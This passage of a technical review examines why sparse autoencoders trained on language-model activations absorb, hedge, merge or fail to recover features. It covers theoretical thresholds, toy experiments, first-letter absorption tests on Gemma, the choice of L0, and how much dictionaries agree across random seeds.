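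The theorem also leaves out some alternatives, so its threshold is best read as a comparison of two particular codes. For two active children, a child dictionary could use just one of its atoms. This takes one latent, as the parent atom does, but with α = 1 the best such code has a squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 for the parent atom. So at k = 2 the parent atom is never the best choice if the child dictionary can use any code. With spare atoms, a dictionary that has an atom for each combination of children beats both of the strategies compared, since it reconstructs exactly with one latent, though four children would need 15 such atoms.

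Zhang and colleagues analysed one alternative, a dictionary with the parent atom and some of the separate rᵢ directions. When this dictionary uses more than one latent but fewer than k, at least one of the pure strategies does at least as well at the same λ.

### What the tests of this threshold found

For the synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20,000 vectors for each of 30 combinations of K and α². They recorded the λ at which the parent code began to give a lower objective value for at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. This λ was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 cases. The test mostly checks the arithmetic, since it compares the same two objective values as the theorem and involves no training, but it does show that using the most common k for a whole data set is a good approximation.

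They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, and in 12 of them the switch came within one step of the predicted setting. The other four combinations were all at K = 16, where the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for individual children.

Testing a language model is harder because nobody knows the true α or the number of active children. Zhang and colleagues tested Pythia-160m, a small open model, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of which others. They estimated α² from the activations and used the family's size K in place of k. Their first test, which they preregistered, measured how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. Families with a higher threshold should share it less often, so a correlation of −0.6 or lower would count as a pass. The correlation was +0.41, which they attribute partly to family size, because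 members of a small family share a latent more often by chance.

A new measure, developed next on 50 families, takes how well the SAE's atoms match the family's shared direction and subtracts how well they match the children's directions on average. A higher threshold should make this gap smaller. After controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. With no further changes to the method, the correlations on new families were −0.61 and −0.91. Replacing the true children with unrelated words did not reproduce the effect in 500 random trials.

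The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the result is only weak evidence about the threshold. With family size held fixed, the estimated threshold depends mainly on α², which measures how much the members' activations differ. The test therefore shows that families whose members' activations differ more have a smaller gap between parent and child matches, which many accounts of SAEs would probably predict. These TopK SAEs also had no penalty weight λ to compare with the threshold λ_c.

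Zhang and colleagues also added directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured its preference for the correct category word. Adding the family direction raised the median score by 0.0523, subtracting it lowered the score by 0.0474, and random directions had almost no effect. Adding a child direction raised the median by the same 0.0523. The model's output therefore responds to the subspace that parent and child share, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the parent atom within it.

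### When training minimises reconstruction error

The dictionary is less determined when the loss has no sparsity penalty and the encoder enforces sparsity instead, as in a TopK SAE. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It assumes features are so rare that inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. The approximate loss is then zero exactly when the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature's direction from inputs where only that feature is active. With more latents than features, many SAEs do this. The paper gives an example with four features in which the loss is almost zero although none of the learned directions matches a true one.

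They also prove that the loss is *piecewise biconvex*. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, the loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa. It need not be convex in both together, so training can stall where changing either one alone does not help. In their simplest example, one latent responds to two perpendicular features and a second latent never fires. The first latent's atom is the average of the two directions, and the total loss is 1 even though a perfect solution exists. Here features merge because training gets stuck short of the best solution, whereas in Dorrell's theory the best dictionary can itself mix features.

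Such traps exist for every way an encoder can group the features among latents, provided that some latent responds to at least two features. Tang and colleagues apply this to dog breeds. If one latent can respond to four breeds, an encoder can also have one latent respond to border collies and another to the other three breeds. That resembles absorption, but the approximation drops every input with two active features. A dog direction that never occurs without the animal direction therefore has no weight in this loss, so the theory does not cover that nested pair.

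Extra information about the true features can narrow the choice among equivalent dictionaries. When Tang and colleagues held some latents close to known directions, a TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the remaining features in artificial data, up from 84.9%.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) separates the failures by when they arise. It analyzes an objective that measures how much of the remaining error lies far enough along a direction to pass the sparsity threshold. Merging and splitting follow directly from this objective, even with unlimited data. Absorption arises as directions are chosen in sequence, because earlier choices change the error that remains for later ones. Different early choices can lead to different final dictionaries, so the random seed can matter.

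The paper also proves that finding a feature's direction does not in general guarantee finding the inputs on which it is active, or vice versa. In the absorbed dictionary, for example, the animal latent has the right direction but is active on the wrong inputs, while the dog latent is active on the right inputs but has the wrong direction.

### The general problem

Levine poses the open problem of when minimisers of the L1 objective recover the true directions and when they merge them. A solution would cover all these cases, and noisy data too. It should depend on the sparsity, the sample size, the correlations and the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two feature directions.

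Dorrell's condition excludes strictly nested latents. If two features ever appear together, the true directions are not optimal for a dictionary with enough spare atoms. Plascencia notes that the exact minimiser merges two nested features, though none of 200 SAEs trained on larger artificial data did so. The hard cases are dictionaries of the right size whose features are nearly nested.

The boundary there may well be gradual. Suppose one dog input in a hundred is a hot dog, with r but no v, and the animal atom is fixed at v. Under Dorrell's objective, the best δ is about 0.09 at λ = 0.001 and about 0.43 at λ = 0.005. By λ = 0.01, the dog atom has absorbed v completely. Dorrell notes that correlated features mix slightly whenever λ is above zero, so a useful theorem would also have to include λ and a threshold for how much mixing still counts as recovery.

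## What happens when features are correlated and the dictionary is too small or too sparse?

In the examples so far, the dictionary was large enough to have an atom for every feature, and mixed atoms lowered the sparsity penalty. But language models probably represent more features than any SAE has latents, so some features have no latent of their own. Minimising squared error then produces mixed atoms even without a sparsity penalty, and a loose correlation between two features is enough. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and contrasted it with absorption.

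### One latent for animals and dogs

Suppose an SAE has a single latent for the animal and dog example. Ideally its atom would be v, which leaves out r, the part that distinguishes dogs. Every dog would then have a squared error of 1, and other animals would have no error.

Adding a tenth as much r as v to the atom and rescaling it to length 1 lowers the squared error for a dog from 1 to 0.80 and raises it for any other animal from 0 to 0.01. Other animals are four times as common as dogs, but the average over all inputs still falls, from 0.050 to 0.042, because squaring makes one large error count much more than several small ones.

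This calculation left out the offset b, which can supply the average activation vector. With the best b, an atom at angle θ from v has an average squared error of

0.1875 sin²θ + 0.0475 cos²θ − 0.075 sin θ cos θ

The first two numbers are the variances of the animal and dog features (0.25 × 0.75 and 0.05 × 0.95). The third is twice their covariance, 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0375, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For a small tilt, the last term lowers the error in proportion to θ, while the other two change it only in proportion to θ². Some tilt towards r therefore always helps. The best angle satisfies

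tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (animal variance − dog variance) = 0.075/0.14

which gives θ ≈ 14°. The error there is 0.038, compared with 0.0475 for an atom along v. If the two features had the same frequencies but occurred independently, the covariance would be zero and the best angle would be 0°.

Mixing is worst when the two features are equally common. The formula then gives a best angle of 45° for any positive correlation, however weak, so the single atom is an even blend of both. When the correlation is weak, though, blending lowers the error only a little.

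A dictionary that is too small may blend features even when they almost never occur together. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves that, when features are very rare, each atom of the best small dictionary is the top eigenvector of a sum of matrices, one for each feature the atom covers. If those features have similar directions, the atom will usually lie between them.

### The sign of the correlation

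Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When they used the animal and dog frequencies, the latent's cosine similarity with the dog direction was about a quarter of its similarity with the animal direction. The latent therefore tilted about 14° from the animal direction toward the dog direction, as the formula predicts. The encoder and the atom tilted by about the same amount.

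When the two features were independent and present on 25% and 20% of inputs, the latent matched the first feature exactly. The offset b learned the second feature's direction with length 0.2, which is that feature's average. The offset acts like a latent that is always on, so every feature is in effect its child.

Rain and umbrellas are an example of a loose positive correlation. In this example, rain appears on 25% of inputs, and umbrellas appear on 20% of the rainy inputs and 10% of the dry ones. If the loss is squared error alone, the formula gives the rain latent a tilt of about 13° towards umbrellas. The trained latent mixed the two features when the L1 coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.1. A tilted rain latent also fires a little for umbrellas without rain, and a strong enough L1 penalty on this extra firing prevents the tilt. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent the tilt for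 animals and dogs, because r never appears without v, so the tilted latent never fires on extra inputs.

When two features are negatively correlated, the atom for one tilts away from the other. Suppose sunglasses appear on 10% of rainy inputs and 20% of dry ones. The offset already adds the average amount of "sunglasses" to every reconstruction, which is too much when it rains, so the rain atom can lower the error by subtracting some. The formula gives a tilt of about 20° away from sunglasses. The covariance is the same size as for umbrellas, but the tilt is larger because the two features are closer in frequency. Chanin and colleagues also found this negative component, and a stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, since subtracting a direction never makes the latent fire more often.

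Most pairs of topics are probably negatively correlated, because a text about one is usually not about the other. A narrow SAE's latent for French poetry could therefore contain a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, along with small components of many other features.

With a second latent, the SAE learned both true directions in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the low L1 coefficient of 0.001. The mixing in these cases therefore came from having only one latent. This fits Dorrell's finding that loose correlation need not make a two-atom dictionary unstable.

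### Hedging and absorption

A second latent does not help with nested features. It replaces hedging with absorption, which has a different cause and leaves different marks on the SAE:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared error, when one of the features has no latent | Sparsity pressure, when both features have latents |
| Dependence required | Any correlation, positive or negative | One feature implies the other |
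| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder of the animal latent | Adds some of r | Subtracts r |
| Decoder | The animal atom tilts towards r | The animal atom stays at v, and the dog atom includes v |

Hedging therefore makes the animal latent fire more strongly for dogs than for other animals, whereas absorption makes it fire weakly or not at all for dogs. A researcher who makes the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption will get more hedging. In Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, this trade-off occurs within a single model.

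### Looking for hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million tokens. They also continued training a copy without the new latents and compared the old atoms in the two versions.

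To compute the *hedging degree*, they project the change in each old atom onto the space spanned by the 64 new atoms and take the length of the result. They subtract the length they get using 64 random directions instead, then average over all old atoms. They used atoms because, under absorption, adding a latent for a child feature should change the parent's encoder but not its atom.

In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but still above zero at 65,536. Layer and L0 made less difference. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest code values across a whole batch of inputs so that L0 is fixed only on average, had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty. This may be because the L1 penalty can remove mixing caused by positive correlation.

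They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheet files in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly links stylesheets but can link other files too. We would expect this if the more general "rel" latent had been representing part of the stylesheet feature.

Random directions are a weak baseline for this measure, because trained atoms probably concentrate where the activations vary most and would overlap more than random ones even without hedging. The trend with width also arises partly because the number of added latents stays fixed. Adding 64 latents to 128 enlarges the dictionary by half, but adding 64 to 65,536 enlarges it by only 0.1%, and most of the old latents are then unrelated to the new ones. The experiment is good evidence that old atoms change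 when related latents are added, but it does not measure how much hedging remains in a wide SAE.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still fail to reconstruct some inputs accurately if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose rain appears alone on 10% of inputs, umbrellas appear alone on another 10%, and both appear together on another 10%, always at strength 1. If only one latent can be active per input, a dictionary with the correct atoms and no offset has an error of 1 on every input that contains both features, so its average error is 0.1.

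If the rain atom is instead tilted 32° towards umbrellas, the rain latent can represent both rain alone and rain with umbrellas with a small error in each case, and the average error falls to 0.038. Tilting the umbrella atom instead of the rain atom works equally well, so two different dictionaries tie for the lowest error, and neither matches the true features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this in trained SAEs. Its smaller data set had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five directions.

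They then initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other features each gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of each other's features. When they made the correlations negative, the added components were negative too. Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, so the mixing was not a failure to find that dictionary.

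A larger data set had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active per input. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, and every latent in the trained SAE was mixed. With only 5 active latents for about 11 active features, most of the active features on a typical input go unrepresented, and a mixed atom can supply part of what is missing.

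### Too many active latents

Too high an L0 also produces wrong atoms, but for a different reason. Many dictionaries besides the correct one would reconstruct the input well, because the spare active latents can offset one another's errors. At an L0 of 18, the trained SAE mixed features in some latents, though many others were still correct. Plascencia's SAEs may be an extreme case. They reconstructed almost perfectly with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and few of their atoms came close to a true feature.

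Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the L0 during training. When it started at 20 and fell to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the right features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The mixed dictionary learned at low L0 appears to be a local minimum that training cannot easily leave, so it is safer to start with L0 too high than too low.

Extra width does not solve the problem either. SAEs with more latents than true features learn combination atoms, learn duplicate latents, or leave some latents unused, according to one reply in the discussion of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a LessWrong forum post about the same toy experiments.

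### A test for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the true features. An atom that represents a single feature should be nearly perpendicular to inputs that do not contain that feature. If the atom also contains parts of other features, it will have a larger dot product with many of those inputs.

Their test has four steps:

1. Take b activation vectors and subtract the offset from each.
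2. Compute the dot product of every vector with every atom.
3. Sort all these values together, from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value at position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0.

On average, n atoms per input have a dot product at least this large. A researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and picks the L0 with the lowest score. On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms was also lowest at this L0.

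They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models. For Llama-3.2-1b, the score had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat above that. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, where small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers on more than 100 tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well be mixed.

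The agreement with the classification results makes the test more credible, but it may be wrong to look for a single best L0. At an L0 of 750, most of the dot products in Gemma were closer to zero than at 200, but a second group had very large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were firing too rarely and others too often. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did better at high L0.

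The best L0 probably also depends on the width, because a feature without a latent does not count toward L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, with 34 features active on average. They chose an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most types of SAE with 4,096 latents.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

Researchers often compare SAE methods by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the method with the higher curve. In the 50-feature experiment, they would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the mixed SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their atoms barely resembled the true features. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity therefore does not show that a dictionary is closer to the true features.

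*SynthSAEBench* reports the same problem on a larger scale. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which subtract each active latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly, but their latents matched the features best. Their average F1 score, which is lower when latents fire without their feature or miss it, peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

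When the benchmark's features became more correlated, most SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would have this effect, since stronger correlations make mixed atoms more useful for reconstruction. The effect was small, probably because the benchmark's hierarchy and superposition cause larger errors.

An SAE can also reconstruct well but learn the wrong atoms when the features are independent and both the width and the L0 are correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9%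 of the features.

When feature frequencies varied widely, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b while forcing every atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained about 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when its atoms stay close to their random starting directions.

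## Do trained sparse autoencoders show the predicted absorption and merging?

For nested features, the dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty is the absorbed one. Training may not find it, because gradient descent can get stuck and an SAE has to compute its codes in one step. Trained SAEs do absorb features in very small experiments, and there is good evidence that they also do so in language models. But on a larger artificial data set, they neither recovered the features nor merged them.

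### Four features

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on four perpendicular features of strength 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three was present in 5%. They trained an SAE on 100 million of these inputs, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the four features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 (dog) could appear only with feature 0 (animal), still on 5% of inputs, the dog atom pointed along v + r and the animal latent was off for every dog. The SAE still recovered the two features that had stayed independent. Only the dependence between features 0 and 1 had changed, so the nesting caused the absorption.

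Next they let the strength of the animal feature vary slightly. For a dog with animal strength 1, the animal latent fired at 0.22 and the dog latent at 1.27. These values fit the family of exact dictionaries at δ ≈ 0.78, which gives codes of 1 − δ = 0.22 and √(1 + δ²) = 1.27. When the animal strength dropped to 0.75, just below δ, the animal latent switched off. The SAE therefore reconstructed a few unusual dogs with a small error, which allowed a lower penalty on the rest, as Dorrell's analysis of the optimum predicts. When 5% of dog inputs lacked the animal feature, the codes fit a smaller δ of about 0.32.

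Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The SAE was trained on data with 12 features and could use an average of two latents per input (an L0 of 2). The correct dictionary needs an average of 2.14 latents and the absorbed one needs 1.90, so only the absorbed dictionary fits within the limit. The result might have been different at an L0 of 3.

### The first letter of a word

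Chanin and colleagues tested language models on the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. The word "short" implies "starts with S", so the letter is the parent and the word is the child.

They gave Gemma-2-2b prompts that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word. They used the activation vectors at the new word to train one *probe* per letter, where a probe is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples. For each probe, they then looked for the latent with the most similar encoder direction. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

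In every SAE, the letter latents classified words less well than the probes did. The letter latents made few false alarms but missed many words in SAEs with a low L0, while in SAEs with a high L0 they missed few words but made many false alarms.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

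To check whether the model uses the S component, the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the scores of the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the S direction from its atom, zeroing the rest had almost no effect. The model therefore relies on the S component of the "short" latent to spell the word, and this test is stronger evidence of that than the similarity of two directions.

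Their absorption rate applies the same idea to many words:

1. Find the latents that together detect a letter, adding another only if it raises the classification score by more than 0.03. This keeps separate latents for "L" and "l" from counting as absorption.
2. Take the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1 and its atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
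4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The similarity threshold is so low that about one in nine random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional space would pass, so the test depends mostly on the removal effect. The rate probably understates absorption, because it ignores words that several latents absorb together and words on which the letter latent still fires weakly. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

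Absorption occurred in every SAE tested: the Gemma Scope SAEs, and SAEs trained for the study with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and with TopK on the Llama model. The absorption rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Both trends fit the theory, since a wider SAE has more latents for individual words and training for a lower L0 more strongly favors switching off the letter latent.

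### Newer SAEs on the same test

These results come from small models and SAEs from 2024. SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests, now includes a revised version of the absorption measure. Instead of the removal experiment, it checks whether other latents supply the missing part of the probe direction, so it works at every layer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the score with a latent that fails to fire on three out of ten words starting with S. If other latents make up for all three, the score is 30%. The paper also reports higher absorption at low L0. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a fractional version, which also counts words on which the letter latent fires too weakly, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

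*Tree SAE* (2026) reports that two newer types of SAE, Tree and Matryoshka, scored better than TopK SAEs across sparsity levels. Both are designed to represent general and specific features. In the same tests, matching-pursuit SAEs scored much worse than TopK SAEs.

Small differences in absorption score may not mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other SAEBench tests, leaving out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure. The audit compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds, and only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants. The absorption score may be no more precise, and checking this would require repeating the test over several seeds.

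### Combination latents and tied encoders

An L1 penalty can favour atoms that mix features even when no feature is nested inside another. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes a hypothetical SAE with three latents and three features to learn, two common and one rare. The SAE might use one latent for each common feature and the third for their combination, and never represent the rare feature.

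How rare the third feature has to be depends on the penalty. Suppose the features are perpendicular with strength 1, the common pair appears together on 10% of inputs, the rare feature appears alone, and λ is 0.1. With the best possible codes, the dictionary with the combination atom has a lower loss than the correct dictionary if the rare feature appears on less than about 0.6% of inputs. Till argued that adding latents might not help, because the two common features can combine in many proportions and the SAE may use the new latents for those combinations.

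*Broken Latents* (2024), a follow-up to *A is for Absorption* by some of the same researchers, tests an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. The SAE learned all four features, but it also learned a duplicate of one and a combination latent for two of them. When both of those features were present, only the combination latent fired. The other two latents never fired.

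A *tied* SAE, which uses each latent's atom as its encoder direction, learned the four correct atoms and left the other four latents unused. It also recovered a parent and two children when it had more latents than there were features. The animal and dog example shows why tying helps. In every exact dictionary of that family, the animal atom is v and its latent's encoder direction is v − δr, so the two match, as tying requires, only when δ = 0.

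Tying does not solve the problem when the dictionary is too small. In a test with 20 features and five latents, a parent feature had no latent of its own, but its two children did. Each child's latent included part of the parent and a negative part of the other child, an effect called hedging. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b also showed patterns that looked like absorption. An extra penalty on weak firing fixed the toy SAEs, but the researchers could not get it to work well on language models.

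### 256 features in 64 dimensions

These toy data sets have few features, mostly at right angles. Levine's research agenda proposed a larger experiment, problem MAIS-O43, to map the conditions under which autoencoders merge features instead of recovering them. Plascencia carried out part of that experiment.

The data come from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. The experimenter chooses what fraction are nested. Ordinary features are each active on 1 input in 32, so without nesting about eight are active at once. In a nested pair, the child is active only when its parent is, and appears on 1 input in 1,024. The SAE is the plain type with an L1 penalty but no offset b.

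The problem also fixes the definitions of the outcomes:

- Recovery means that all 256 features have their own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- A merge is an atom that is almost exactly a mixture of two features and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each.
- A split is a feature that two or more atoms match at 0.95 or above.

The full plan has 165 settings, which combine 11 nesting fractions, five values of λ and three dictionary sizes, with 20 training runs each. Plascencia followed the protocol exactly for ten settings, or 200 runs. None recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and an atom occurred (0.42%). Five of these settings, averaged over their 20 runs, show the pattern:

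| Nested pairs | λ | Latents | Median best cosine per feature | Features with an atom at 0.90 or above | Active latents per input | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 120 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 115 | 4.1 |

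Plascencia calls this outcome a "diffuse phase". The reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the squared length of the data, yet most features had no close atom. The atoms were still closer to the features than random directions would be, as the best of 256 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given feature. Counting even extremely weak activity, the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

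Such dense codes make good reconstruction easy. If the atoms are 64 perpendicular directions and their 64 opposites, a one-step encoder can reproduce every vector in the space exactly with at most 64 active latents, whatever the features are. The trained SAEs had more than 64 active latents in all ten settings, so their near-perfect reconstruction is almost no evidence about whether they found the features.

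Plascencia also checked whether the SAEs needed more training. At the best setting for 256 latents, doubling the number of updates raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on random batches of 4,096 vectors, as is usual for SAEs, gave 0.739 and was about 64 times faster. Plascencia then ran all 165 settings with random batches, another 3,300 runs, and again found no recovery and no merge. A third of these runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered 256 features. Among the others, the best setting, which had no nesting, matched 4.6% of the features on average.

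### Does this count against the theory?

The experiment shows that trained SAEs can end up far from both the true dictionary and the merged one. But it is a poor test of absorption, because recovery failed even when no features were nested. If an SAE has no clear animal or dog latent, we cannot tell whether one has absorbed the other. Raising the fraction of nested pairs also makes the child features rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

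The strict thresholds could also hide partial absorption. For a perpendicular pair, a dog atom with δ between about 0.33 and 0.48 counts as neither recovered nor merged. An atom with more than a trace of a third feature doesn't count as merged either. But the thresholds alone don't explain the result, since most features had no atom close to 0.9.

With about eight active features in 64 dimensions, this setup is more crowded than most toy experiments, but the codes are not ambiguous. Any 64 of these random directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 65, and the classical condition guarantees unique codes for up to 32 active features. A method that knew the dictionary could therefore, in principle, have recovered the true codes.

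The type of SAE may matter more. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that their TopK SAE recovered far more features than the other types because strictly limiting the number of active features per input makes alternative representations harder to find in training. Plascencia tested only plain L1 SAEs, so a TopK SAE might do much better on the same data.

### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

An SAE's encoder often cannot compute the optimal codes that the theory assumes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall the *amortisation gap*.

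A latent's value is w·x + c, or zero if that is negative. For this value to equal one feature's strength exactly, whatever that strength is and whichever other features are present, c must be 0, and w must have dot product 1 with that feature's direction and 0 with every other direction that can appear with it. In Plascencia's data without nesting, no w works, because the other 255 directions span all 64 dimensions and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. A negative c can cut off weak interference, but it also makes the latent's value too small when its feature is present.

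O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, a one-step encoder cannot compute all the correct codes, even when a slower method could.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, a separate search for each input gave codes that matched the true ones over 10% better than an SAE's did. The atoms learned with this search also matched the true atoms about 10% better, as did those of an SAE with an extra encoder layer. The gap grew in a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. A weak encoder can therefore worsen the learned dictionary as well as the codes. But the features were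 all uncorrelated, so these experiments do not show how the encoder affects absorption.

The encoder is not the cause of absorption in the four-feature experiment, because the features are perpendicular and a one-step encoder can compute the correct codes exactly. It is a plausible cause of the diffuse phase, but Plascencia also lists the large number of features, the finite sample and the training path as possible explanations. Finding the best codes for the dictionaries that Plascencia's SAEs learned would help distinguish between these explanations.

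A stronger encoder does not necessarily produce a better dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in their artificial benchmark while keeping the same 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. Matching-pursuit SAEs used this overlap to improve reconstruction, so they explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

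When features are nested, the absorbed codes and atoms are optimal under an L1 penalty, so an encoder that brings an SAE closer to the optimum could increase absorption. The poor absorption scores of matching-pursuit SAEs in *Tree SAE* would fit this, although those SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising L1.

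## How far do dictionaries trained on the same model disagree?

SAEs trained on the same activations can differ because several dictionaries fit the data equally well, or because different random initializations lead to different solutions. Comparing trained SAEs measures the combined effect of both. Researchers have found that between 30% and over 90% of latents are shared, depending on the SAEs and on what counts as a match.

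### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The first two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and reconstructed the output of one sublayer of Pythia-160m.

They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

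Only 42% of latents passed, and only 30% did for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so most of the latents that failed did so by a wide margin.

The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. These latents scored lower on interpretability on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in a second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. An auditor who trains a single SAE will therefore probably miss some interpretable features that another seed would find.

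The overlap fell when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This fits an earlier result from Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and found that 94% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a latent in another SAE of the same size.

### A more favourable measurement

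Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs can be high and that researchers should report it routinely. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average similarity that Wang and colleagues use, except that it ignores the sign of each cosine:

PW-MCC = (1/m) × the largest possible sum of |dᵢ · d′ⱼ| over one-to-one pairings

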